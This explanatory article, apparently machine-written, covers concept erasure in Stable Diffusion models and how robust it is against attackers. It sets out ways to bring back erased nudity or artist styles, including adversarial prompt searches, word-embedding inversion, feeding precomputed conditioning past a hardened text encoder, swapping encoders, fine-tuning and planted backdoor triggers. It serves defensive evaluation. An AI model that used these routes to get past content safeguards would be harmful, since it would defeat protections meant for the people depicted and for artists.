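# Can a robust text encoder protect an image model whose denoiser accepts any embedding?

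## How an image model receives its prompt, and what concept erasure changes

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of downloadable image models, has two main neural networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and a denoiser turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by those vectors. Developers train the denoiser on very large collections of captioned images from the web, and it learns abilities that many of them would rather not distribute, such as drawing nudity or imitating a living artist. Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces one chosen concept. It matters most when a model is released with open weights, which means anyone can download its parameters and run or change them, because the developer then cannot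 refuse requests through a server.

Much of the research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Later models have different components. For example, *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder and made the denoiser three times larger. These models still turn a prompt into an image in broadly the same way, and version 1.4 is the simplest to follow.

### From prompt to image

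For the prompt "a lighthouse in the style of Van Gogh", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and pads the list to 77 positions. A lookup table then maps each token to a word embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that doesn't depend on the surrounding words. The text encoder updates each vector using the ones before it, so the vector at "Gogh" depends on "Van" and "style". Its output is also 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. *How Stable Diffusion Works*, an introductory course page from Lilly Tech Systems, gives the same dimensions. These 59,136 numbers are the conditioning, and they are all the denoiser receives of the prompt.

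According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, the encoder is the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. The developers kept it fixed while they trained the denoiser. In the original research design, however, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues trained the encoder and denoiser together (*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, 2021).

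The denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. An image autoencoder, a separate pair of networks, shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight, so a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. Generation starts from a latent of pure random noise, so the same prompt gives a different lighthouse from a different random start. At every step the denoiser, in this model a U-Net, takes the current latent, the step number and the conditioning, and predicts the noise in the latent. A sampling routine removes part of that noise, and the result goes into the next step. After dozens of steps (CompVis used 50 in its evaluations), the second half of the autoencoder, the image decoder, expands the clean latent into pixels.

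The conditioning enters the U-Net through layers called cross-attention, which appear at many depths in the network. Rombach and colleagues define each of them as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(x_t),\quad K=W_K\,z,\quad V=W_V\,z.$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\varphi(x_t)$ denotes the U-Net's intermediate features at each image location, $z$ is the conditioning, $d$ is the length of a key vector, and the three matrices $W$ are learned. Each image location produces a query $Q$. The layer compares that query with 77 keys, one per token position, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to give the location a weighted mixture of the 77 values. For example, a patch of sky may get most of its mixture from "Van Gogh", while a patch of the tower may get most of its mixture from "lighthouse".

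The keys and values depend only on $z$, and nothing in the formula depends on how $z$ was produced. The software also separates the text encoder from the U-Net. The sampling loop in Calvin University's teaching notebook, *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, passes the conditioning to the U-Net as an ordinary input, and the official download, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, stores the two models in separate folders.

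Training the denoiser comes down to one loss, the average squared error of its noise prediction:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,z,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,z)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Training samples an image with latent $x$ and caption conditioning $z$, picks a random step $t$, and mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into $x$ to obtain $x_t$. The denoiser, with parameters $\theta$, predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,z)$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to bring this prediction closer to $\epsilon$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the random choices of captioned image, $t$, and $\epsilon$.

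A model that samples straight from this prediction tends to follow the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, which runs the denoiser twice at each step and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,z)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right].$$

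The symbol $\varnothing$ is the conditioning of an empty prompt, and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the prediction that the sampler uses in place of the plain one. The guidance scale $\alpha$, commonly 7.5, sets how far the prediction moves in the direction that the prompt adds. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a strength $w$, which equals $\alpha-1$. The denoiser needs some training without text to make a meaningful empty-prompt prediction, so CompVis dropped the conditioning from 10% of the training examples for version 1.4.

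Let $\tau$ be the text encoder and $G$ the rest of the model, which consists of the denoiser with its sampling loop and the image decoder. The whole model is then $G\circ\tau$. The encoder turns a prompt $p$ into conditioning $z=\tau(p)$, and $G$ turns $z$ into an image. Because the starting noise is random, the same $z$ may produce one image that shows a given concept and another that doesn't. Let $h^*(z)$ be the probability that $G$ shows the concept when given $z$. A user who types the prompt $p$ therefore sees the concept with probability $h^*(\tau(p))$. There are finitely many prompts of at most 77 tokens, so they reach only finitely many points in the 59,136-dimensional space of conditionings, but $h^*$ is defined at every point in that space.

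### Training the concept away

The erasure method to which most later ones refer is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built from the guidance formula. They start from a statement about probabilities. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the original model, $c$ a short description of the concept, and $x$ an image. The edited model, with parameters $\theta$, should satisfy

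$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The better the description fits an image, in the original model's own estimate, the more probability that image loses, and $\eta$ sets how sharply. Bayes' rule rewrites $P(c\mid x)$ in terms of $P(x\mid c)$ and $P(x)$, and since a diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to scale, the gradient of a log-probability, the statement about images turns into one about noise predictions. Training then minimises

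$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]\Big)\right\|_2^2\right],$$

where $c$ inside a prediction means the conditioning for that description. The large bracket is the guidance formula with $\alpha$ set to $-\eta$. It is what the original model would predict if someone guided it away from the concept, and the edited model learns to give that prediction when the prompt names the concept.

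The procedure keeps a frozen copy of the original model. The model under training partly denoises a latent with "Van Gogh" as its prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and a combination of the two predictions becomes the training target. No one has to collect images, because the two models produce all the training data. Gandikota and colleagues needed 1,000 gradient steps on one example at a time, compared with the 150,000 GPU-hours that CompVis reports for training Stable Diffusion version 1. Researchers still use the loss as a baseline. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) compares against it on flow-matching models, a newer kind of image generator, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes the adaptation, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of noise.

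The loss directly constrains the denoiser only at the conditioning for $c$. Its effect on $h^*$ at the conditioning for a synonym, a misspelling or a nonsense string depends on how the change generalises, and that depends on which parameters the training is allowed to update.

### Where an edit can go

Cross-attention is the narrowest place to erase a concept inside the denoiser. Gandikota and colleagues compared attention maps for two similar images of cars, one with the word "car" in its prompt and one without. Cross-attention's contribution to the car's features depended on whether the prompt contained the word. Self-attention, in which image locations exchange information with each other, contributed either way. They therefore offer two versions of ESD. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and erasing Van Gogh with it barely changes other painters' styles. ESD-u trains all the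 other layers of the U-Net and removes traces of Van Gogh from many styles besides his. They recommend ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear in images even when the prompt never mentions it.

Cross-attention can be edited without training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) recalculates the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in one least-squares step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives a general form for such methods, in which the new matrix maps the conditioning for "Van Gogh" to what the old matrix produced for a harmless substitute such as "artist". *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes both ESD-x and UCE among its baselines, so edits limited to cross-attention are still in use.

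Researchers disagree about how wide an edit needs to be. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) favours ESD-x because the wider version, ESD-u, can badly degrade the concepts that should remain. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes the case for ESD-u even on nudity. It speculates that the difficulty comes from the training target, negative guidance, rather than the choice of layers. An edit can also cover the whole denoiser, or train it against attacks, as the STEREO method does.

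A defender can instead change the text encoder, leaving the U-Net alone and training $\tau$ until the prompt "Van Gogh" yields roughly the conditioning that "artist" used to yield. AdvUnlearn does this with adversarial prompts in the training loop. In the notation above, an encoder edit replaces $\tau$ with some $\tau'$ and leaves $h^*$ unchanged, while an edit to the denoiser changes $h^*$. Kim and Qi see a practical advantage in being able to reuse an edited CLIP encoder in any other image model that relies on the same CLIP.

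Finally, a safeguard can sit outside both networks. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that censors an image when it detects nudity, and other schemes screen the prompt or steer the guidance during sampling. None of these changes the weights, and anyone who runs the model themselves can leave them out. Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as a fix for this weakness, claiming that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

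### How researchers score an erasure

An evaluation has to show that the concept is gone and that the rest of the model still works. The usual test for nudity is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, though many contain no explicit words. A detector called NudeNet checks the images for exposed body parts. With this test, Gandikota and colleagues found nudity in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 134 after they applied ESD-u. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had retrained on filtered data, still produced 417 such images.

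For objects, an image classifier replaces the detector. Across ten object classes, it recognised the named object in 78.2% of images from the original model and 12.6% after erasure. Erasure worked much less well for churches, which were still recognised in 54.2% of images because the edit had removed crosses and left the buildings. Styles have no reliable detector, so the same researchers asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Imitations by the unedited model averaged 3.21, slightly above genuine works by a similar artist (3.16), and fell to 1.12 after erasure with ESD-x.

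Three metrics measure how much erasing a concept damages the model's other outputs. FID is a distance between generated and real images, computed over many ordinary captions, and a lower value means better image quality. CLIP score measures how well each image matches its caption. Accuracy on unrelated concepts is the share of generated images in which a classifier still recognises the intended object, for example a golf ball after nudity is erased.

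These measures can move in different directions. With $\eta=1$, erasing nudity improved FID from 14.50 to 13.68, but recognition of ordinary objects fell by 7%. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that FID improved because the reference photographs contain no nudity. CLIP score hardly changed, from 0.1592 to 0.1585, and it is a crude measure here because the real photographs scored only 0.1561. Recognition accuracy is the most informative of the three. It also shows the damage done by a stronger edit. Raising $\eta$ to 10 removed 92% of the nudity instead of 83%, but with a 34% loss of object recognition.

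When someone is trying to bring the erased concept back, the main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which a detector finds the concept in the image. Much of this figure depends on the test, including how the detector is used. Gandikota and colleagues ran the unedited model on 4,703 prompts and, using NudeNet, counted 796 images with exposed body parts. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) used the same model, prompts and detector but counted 382, so the baseline differed by about a factor of two before any attack. The two studies probably differed in which body parts they counted and how confident the detector had to be.

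Attacks can bring back an erased concept far more often than ordinary prompts do. When Pham and colleagues prompted their ESD models with the erased object's plain name, 0.2% of images showed a recognisable object. This rose to 60.1% under a word-embedding attack, which searches for a free vector at the encoder's input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For nudity, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 73.24% against ESD under a prompt attack, which searches for ordinary tokens that bring the concept back. By comparison, the 134 detections on I2P amount to under 3% of prompts.

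Such figures can all be correct because they measure different things. A test without an attacker estimates the average probability $h^*(\tau(p))$ over a chosen list of prompts. An attack searches for inputs at which the probability is high, so its result depends on which inputs it can search and for how long. A low ASR shows that this search mostly failed on these prompts, as judged by this detector. A better search can only raise the ASR.

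A defender can try to harden the encoder so that no prompt, however odd, leads to conditioning at which $h^*$ is high, or try to lower $h^*$ itself by editing the denoiser. But if the weights are open, anyone who has them can run $G$ without $\tau$ and give it any conditioning, or retrain either network. The questions are whether a robust text encoder can protect such a model, against whom, and whether erasing the concept inside the denoiser stops anyone the encoder does not.

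## What an attacker can reach, from prompts to weights

Whether a defence can stop an attacker depends on what the attacker can control. A visitor to a website controls little more than the prompt, whereas someone who has downloaded the model can change any of its weights. Several other kinds of access lie between these two. We can distinguish them by splitting the text encoder into two parts, $\tau(p)=F(E(p))$, where $E$ looks up the word embedding for each token and $F$, the rest of the encoder, turns these embeddings into conditioning.

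| Level of access | What the attacker sets | What still stands in the way | Who has this access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompts to a hosted model | The text | The provider's filters and limits, the encoder, the denoiser | Any customer of a hosted image service |
| 2. Prompts found with the help of the weights | The text, chosen by studying the networks | The encoder and the denoiser, plus filters if the model runs on a server | Customers of a service that runs a publicly available model; anyone who downloads a model |
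| 3. Word embeddings | Vectors at the encoder's input | The rest of the encoder ($F$) and the denoiser | Users of downloaded models |
| 4. Conditioning | The vectors that enter the denoiser, set directly or made by another encoder | The denoiser | Users of downloaded models |
| 5. Starting noise or a partial image | The latent from which the denoiser starts | The denoiser | Users of downloaded models; to some extent, customers of services that edit uploaded images |
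| 6. Weights | The parameters of either network | The effort of retraining | Anyone who holds open weights |

The order from prompts to weights is not strict for conditioning and the starting latent. They are separate inputs to the same denoiser, so an attacker may control one without the other.

### Prompts, with and without the weights

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes what a customer of a hosted service can do. The customer can send any prompt, usually paying per query, and receives either an image or a notice that a filter blocked it, but cannot see or set the conditioning. Filters can check the prompt, the finished image, or both. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker compares the image with stored descriptions of 17 unsafe concepts. Customers cannot switch off or skip checks that run on a server, but the checks can fail. Yang and colleagues obtained forbidden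 images from OpenAI's DALL·E 2 with its default filter on.

*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of access to models with an erased concept. Its attack, BEAP, uses only the returned images and can request at most 100 of them for each starting prompt. The researchers did not simulate rate limits or throttling, so their results don't cover a service that allows far fewer attempts. They also object that many earlier attacks produce gibberish prompts, which a simple filter could catch. That objection matters for a model on a server, but a person running the model at home has no filter to get past.

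An attacker with the weights can search for a prompt by calculating how changes in wording affect the denoiser, instead of guessing from finished images. The resulting prompt is ordinary text, so the attacker needs the weights only during the search. Afterwards, the attacker can type the prompt into any hosted copy of the same model or give it to someone who never had the weights. Yang and colleagues treat this reuse of other people's prompts as a separate attack scenario.

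Three well-known evaluations produce such prompts:

- Ring-A-Bell, from Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, needs a public text encoder but no access to the target model, which puts it on the border between the first two levels.
- P4D, from Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, uses the weights of the protected model and of an unprotected one to find a new or modified prompt.
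- UnlearnDiffAtk, from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, uses the protected model's weights and an example image to find a few tokens that go in front of an existing prompt.

Hsu and colleagues could try their prompts on Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and two other online services because their search uses a local encoder and doesn't need access to the target. Yang and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion uses a public CLIP encoder, so an attacker can have an exact copy, while DALL·E 2 uses a private one, so an attacker has to hope that a similar CLIP encoder behaves similarly. If a provider hardens an encoder and keeps it on the server, an attacker likewise has no exact copy and has to rely on a similar encoder.

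More access doesn't guarantee a higher attack success rate, because the access levels describe which inputs an attacker can try, not how well the attacker searches them. Averaged over five erasure methods, none of which hardens the encoder, Komaei Koma and colleagues report 97.8% for BEAP, which has access only to images, and 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which has access to the weights. Results also differ widely at the same level of access. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) tests P4D and its own token search, RECORD, on an ESD model from which Van Gogh's style had been erased. P4D brought the style back in 6.6% of attempts and RECORD in 64.0%, although both use the same two sets of weights.

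### Word embeddings and conditioning

In a word-embedding attack, the attacker adds a "word" that isn't in the vocabulary and whose vector can take any value. The encoder processes it together with the ordinary words around it. The best-known example is Pham and colleagues' Concept Inversion, which later papers often call CCE, after the paper's title. It uses the erased model's weights and some example images to find the vector. Across seven erasure methods, it raised the average share of images with a recognisable erased object from 9.9% to 57.9%.

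A conditioning attack starts after the encoder. The attacker gives the denoiser a $z$ that the model's own encoder didn't produce, either by searching for one or by running a different encoder. The two attacks and ordinary prompting reach three nested sets of conditionings:

$$\{F(E(p))\}\;\subset\;\{F(v)\}\;\subset\;\mathbb{R}^{77\times 768},$$

where $p$ runs over all prompts and $v$ over all sequences of 77 free vectors. The first set is finite. The second is infinite, but it contains only what $F$ can output. The third contains every possible conditioning. The highest value of $h^*$, the probability that the denoiser shows the concept, can only stay the same or rise from one set to the next.

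In practice, word-embedding attacks usually search a small part of the middle set. In the prompt "A painting in the style of [new word]", Pham and colleagues replace the artist's name with one learned vector, so the attack varies 768 numbers. CLIP's encoder works from left to right, so the learned vector cannot affect the conditioning at "painting", which comes before it. A conditioning attack can change the conditioning at every position, including "painting".

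Hardening the encoder changes the first two sets, and a defender can try to make $h^*$ low throughout both. It doesn't change the third set or $h^*$ itself. Swapping the encoder and rerunning the attack's result from the same starting noise shows which kind of attack it is. A word-embedding attack will generally produce a different image, while a conditioning attack will produce the same one, provided the attacker also supplies the empty-prompt conditioning that guidance needs.

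Researchers often describe both as attacks on "embeddings", because the word can mean a vector at either end of the encoder. Textual inversion, the technique behind Pham and colleagues' attack, learns a vector at the encoder's input, but *R.A.C.E* (2024), a paper on robust erasure, describes it as optimising "the conditioning text embedding". *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (2024) also searches for an "embedding", and its formulas pass the learned vector through the text encoder, so it too attacks word embeddings. Beerens and colleagues use "prompt embeddings" for the conditioning itself. They compare a search over tokens, which runs the encoder at every attempt, with a search over vectors that go straight to the denoiser, and they note that the two explore different regions. *TINA* (2026) divides earlier attacks into those that search for tokens and those that work in a "continuous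 embedding space", such as CCE, and has no separate category for attacks that skip the encoder.

The term "white-box" usually means that the attacker can read the weights during the search, but it doesn't specify what the attacker finally submits either. *Dark Miner* (2024) groups CCE with P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk as white-box attacks that optimise "adversarial texts", although CCE produces a vector that nobody can type. Some papers also label the same attack differently. *Dark Miner* classes Ring-A-Bell as black-box, while *TEA* (2026) includes it among its white-box tests.

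*TEA* erases a concept by changing only the text encoder, and the paper reports that erasure there resists adversarial attacks better than erasure elsewhere. Its white-box tests use UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, which all search for adversarial prompts and send them through the changed encoder. The results are therefore evidence about people who type prompts, but these tests don't cover conditioning attacks.

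### What ordinary software accepts

Common software lets users supply the conditioning directly, without taking the model apart. One example is Diffusers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running image models. According to *Text-to-image*, its reference page for Stable Diffusion in version 0.38.0, the prompt is optional, and a user who leaves it out has to pass precomputed conditioning instead. The *Diffusers documentation* describes this input as "pre-generated text embeddings" and explains that the software makes them from the prompt only if the user hasn't provided any. Users can also supply the empty-prompt conditioning through a matching input.

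The option to supply embeddings directly lets people give some words in a prompt more weight than others, so its presence doesn't indicate an intention to attack. Removing it from the library wouldn't help much, since anyone who runs the software can edit it. For a downloaded model, the text encoder is therefore one way to produce input, and the user decides whether to run it. A provider who runs the same software behind a text box can withhold the option, so that every customer's request has to go through the encoder.

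In Diffusers, users can also swap the text encoder without changing the U-Net. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they suggest AdvUnlearn's encoder as a plug-in for other diffusion models. But a user can just as easily restore the original CLIP encoder, which is free to download. This is the easiest conditioning attack because it requires no search.

Users can load learned word embeddings from files, including files that other people have shared online, according to Hugging Face's reference page. The page's example is a public file for a particular cat toy. If someone else has already found and shared a working embedding, an attacker may therefore need no example images, computing power or knowledge of the erasure method.

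Users can also supply the starting latent. Many programs let people choose a random seed, which only selects one random draw, but supplying the latent lets them set every number in it. *TINA* proposes an attack that relies on this control and bypasses the text conditioning, so neither the original encoder nor a hardened one can block it. Supplying a partial image gives the attacker even more influence, though some of the result's content may then come from that image.

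Finally, the library loads LoRA weights, small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour without replacing the whole file. An attacker with this level of access can load them, retrain either network in full, or restore an earlier copy. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) studies a variant in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger that still produces the concept after the concept's name no longer does. The attacker can plant it by altering the weights of the text encoder or the U-Net. An attacker without access to the model's files can instead publish mislabelled images on the web and wait for a developer to train on them.

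### A rule made for testing

Pham and colleagues state their attacker's powers more explicitly than most. The attacker has the erased model's weights and components, knows which erasure method the developer used, can find example images of the concept with a search engine, and has a moderately large amount of computing power. They also assume the attacker can't modify the weights, because otherwise fine-tuning the model on enough example images would be a "trivial approach" to bringing the concept back.

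The rule against changing the weights makes sense for testing whether the concept is still in the model. According to Hugging Face, the U-Net has 860 million parameters, and fine-tuning could use them to store what the example images show. If the concept then reappeared, it would be unclear whether the model had kept it or learned it again. With the weights frozen, the example images can influence only the 768 numbers of the new word embedding, so anything else needed to generate the concept must come from the existing networks.

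Pham and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether a word embedding can teach a model something new. In one, they compared concepts that are common in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts that are probably absent from it. In the other, they trained two small models on handwritten digits and withheld one digit from the second. Textual inversion worked significantly worse on concepts that were missing or poorly represented. This supports their view that a successful attack draws on knowledge already in the model, but it doesn't show that textual inversion adds nothing.

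The same rule is a poor guide to how someone who has the weights would behave. Such a person can fine-tune the files on their own computer, and an attack that researchers exclude as trivial is one that a practical attacker would try early. Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, two of the seven methods in the study, only steer the sampling, so a user at home can turn them off. Yet in the study's test, Pham and colleagues found Safe Latent Diffusion the hardest of the seven to circumvent and had to adapt their attack to get past it.

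Read literally, the rule doesn't protect a hardened encoder either. An attacker can pass precomputed conditioning to the denoiser without changing any weights, which fits all five assumptions. Pham and colleagues had little reason to try this, because most of the methods they tested leave the encoder unchanged, and a free word embedding already brought back many erased concepts. Whether an attacker has to use the encoder matters only when the defence is inside it.

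Kim and Qi write that attacks with access to the denoiser are "rare in real-world scenarios". This is a fair description of hosted services, where the provider keeps the denoiser on its own machines, but not of open releases, where every user receives the whole model, including the denoiser. Hugging Face notes that Stable Diffusion, one such release, can run on a consumer graphics card.

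## The case for hardening the text encoder

The main argument for hardening the encoder is that every prompt sent to a hosted service passes through it, so a defender who controls its output doesn't have to predict the wording of an attack. *TEA* calls the encoder "the entry point through which semantic information is transmitted" to the rest of the model. That description fits both newer models, which use a transformer as their denoiser, and those with a U-Net.

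Supporters of this approach also argue that a concept is easier to isolate in the encoder. Zhang and colleagues and *TEA* both cite a study by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues. According to *TEA*'s summary, individual attributes depend on a few components of the text encoder but are spread over many layers of the U-Net. An edit to the U-Net would then have to change layers that also draw unrelated things. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, prefer the encoder because the denoiser draws the images for all prompts, so it is hard to change its output for unsafe prompts without also changing it for safe ones.

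The text encoder also has fewer parameters than the U-Net, so Zhang and colleagues expect its training to converge sooner. Developers can reuse the hardened encoder in other models built on the same CLIP.

### How AdvUnlearn trains the encoder

AdvUnlearn uses adversarial training, a technique from image classification in which developers generate deceptive inputs during training and teach the classifier to handle them. To erase a concept, Zhang and colleagues repeat two stages 1,000 times. The first searches for an input that brings the concept back, and the second changes the encoder so that this input stops working.

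The search places a free vector in front of the concept's name at the encoder's input. Let $c$ be the concept's name and $c'$ the same name with the extra vector in front. Let $\tau$ be the original encoder, $\tau'$ the one under training, and $\epsilon_{\theta_0}$ the original denoiser, which stays frozen. The search adjusts the vector to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,\tau'(c'))-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,\tau(c))\right\|_2^2\right].$$

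The second prediction is the original model's prediction for the concept. If the difference is small, the new input makes the edited model draw almost what the original would have drawn. The search is therefore the same kind of method as word-embedding attacks, but here it serves only to produce training examples.

The second stage takes the resulting input, $c^*$, and updates the encoder to reduce

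$$L(\tau')=L_{\text{ESD}}(\tau',c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\left\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,\tau'(r))-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,\tau(r))\right\|_2^2\right].$$

The first term is the ESD loss with the adversarial input in place of the concept's plain name. The training signal now passes back through the frozen denoiser and changes the encoder. The second term penalises any change in the predictions for harmless prompts $r$. Its weight $\gamma$ was 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

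Zhang and colleagues added this penalty after an early version, which trained the U-Net without it, raised FID from 18.18 to 26.48. The harmless prompts form a "retain set" of 243 phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by an object's name. A language model first removed any phrase likely to evoke the erased concept.

The composition of the retain set has a large effect on robustness. With object names from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the final attack success rate for nudity was 21.13%. It rose to 38.03% when the researchers skipped the language model's filtering, and to 45.07% when they kept the filter but took the names from another image collection, ImageNet. Raising the penalty weight $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300, but it also raised the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%. AdvUnlearn's main result therefore reflects one choice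 in a trade-off between robustness and CLIP score, and a developer could choose differently.

### Comparing the encoder with the U-Net

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for choosing the encoder. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by applying the same two methods to either the text encoder or the denoiser, then tested the resulting models with the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk.

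| Erasure method | Network trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Moving plain ESD to the encoder almost eliminated successful attacks, but it also badly damaged ordinary images, with an FID of 59.10. A low ASR is weak evidence of robustness when image quality is that poor. Only 2.11% of attacks succeeded against EraseDiff, another method in the study, but its FID was 233.31 and its images looked similar whatever the prompt.

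AdvUnlearn's results are more useful because image quality, measured by FID, was about the same with a hardened text encoder as with a hardened U-Net. The attack succeeded about a third as often against the hardened encoder as against the hardened U-Net.

The comparison doesn't include an encoder trained with the retain-set penalty but without the adversarial search, so it can't show exactly how much the search contributes. Reducing AdvUnlearn's search from 30 steps to one raised the ASR from 21.13% to 28.87%, which suggests that a more thorough search helps. The shorter search also cut the time per training iteration from 78.57 seconds to 12.13 seconds.

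FID also doesn't measure all of the damage. Images matched their captions less well after AdvUnlearn, which lowered the CLIP score from 0.311 to 0.290, while ESD on the U-Net lowered it only to 0.302. Editing the U-Net can also produce a low ASR. SalUn, which changes selected weights there, reached 11.27%, but its FID was 33.62. The results support the narrower claim that hardening the encoder gave a better balance between robustness and image quality.

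AdvUnlearn did even better on narrower concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style in 2% of attempts against AdvUnlearn and 36% against ESD. For churches, the rates were 6% and 60%. The church test used 50 prompts, so 6% is three successes. AdvUnlearn also resisted three other prompt attacks, although a word-embedding attack succeeded more often.

### How much of the encoder to train, and where else it works

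If a few components of the encoder control a concept, training those components might be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training only the first few layers of the encoder and then adding more. One layer was enough for objects and styles. For nudity, the first layers alone gave too little protection, and robustness improved as they trained more layers, though the CLIP score fell slightly.

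The result for nudity differs from Basu and colleagues' finding that editing the early layers is enough to control an image. Zhang and colleagues point out that the earlier work did not include an attacker. An edit that works for a concept's usual name can fail when someone searches for unusual ways to evoke it, and there are many such ways to evoke nudity. The localisation argument is therefore better supported for Van Gogh or a church than for nudity, which most of these defences target.

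The researchers also took the encoder they had hardened for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and installed it in three other models without further training. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is very similar to version 1.4, the ASR for nudity fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. It fell much less in two customised models, from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper. FID rose by two to five points in each case.

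A likely reason is that each denoiser has its own $h^*$, the probability of showing the concept for a given conditioning. AdvUnlearn trains the encoder to map adversarial prompts to conditioning that is harmless for version 1.4's denoiser, but another denoiser may still produce nudity from it. Reusing the encoder saves training, but a developer still has to test it in each new model, since the attack still succeeded more than half the time in DreamShaper.

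### TEA and the discriminator

*TEA* also changes only the encoder, but its training involves neither the denoiser nor a search for attacks. It uses pairs of prompts, one that contains the concept and another, called an anchor, that describes a similar scene without it. For example, a prompt about a topless woman in a garden might have an anchor about a woman in a summer dress in the same garden. For nudity, a language model wrote 50 concept prompts with five anchors each.

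Training then alternates between two networks, a small classifier called the discriminator and the encoder itself. The discriminator receives the encoder's output vector for a single token and predicts whether it came from a concept prompt or an anchor. The encoder's loss falls when the discriminator misclassifies concept vectors as anchor vectors. A further loss keeps the anchors' vectors close to those of the original encoder, so that ordinary prompts retain their meaning. If the training succeeds, the encoder's output no longer contains information about which prompt asked for nudity, so the denoiser cannot act on the request.

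The discriminator examines every token, including shared words such as "garden", because the vector for "garden" also carries information from the words before it. Restricting this training to the words that name the concept raised the attack success rate for MMA-Diffusion prompts from 1.20% to 28.30%. The wording of the anchors mattered less. Replacing them with copies of the concept prompts that left out the concept raised the rate from 1.20% to 4.00%.

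#### A bound on the risk

*TEA* supports the method with a theorem. Let $R_c$ be the average probability that the edited model shows the concept for prompts that ask for it, and $R_s$ the same average for safe prompts. Let $D_c$ and $D_s$ be the distributions of conditioning that the edited encoder produces for the two groups. Given a family $\mathcal{H}$ of yes-or-no classifiers, the divergence between the distributions is

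$$d_{\mathcal H}(D_s,D_c)=2\sup_{q\in\mathcal H}\left|\Pr_{z\sim D_s}[q(z)=1]-\Pr_{z\sim D_c}[q(z)=1]\right|.$$

The supremum picks out the classifier $q$ that best separates the two groups, so the divergence is zero if no classifier in the family can tell them apart. The theorem states that

$$R_c\le R_s+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}(D_s,D_c).$$

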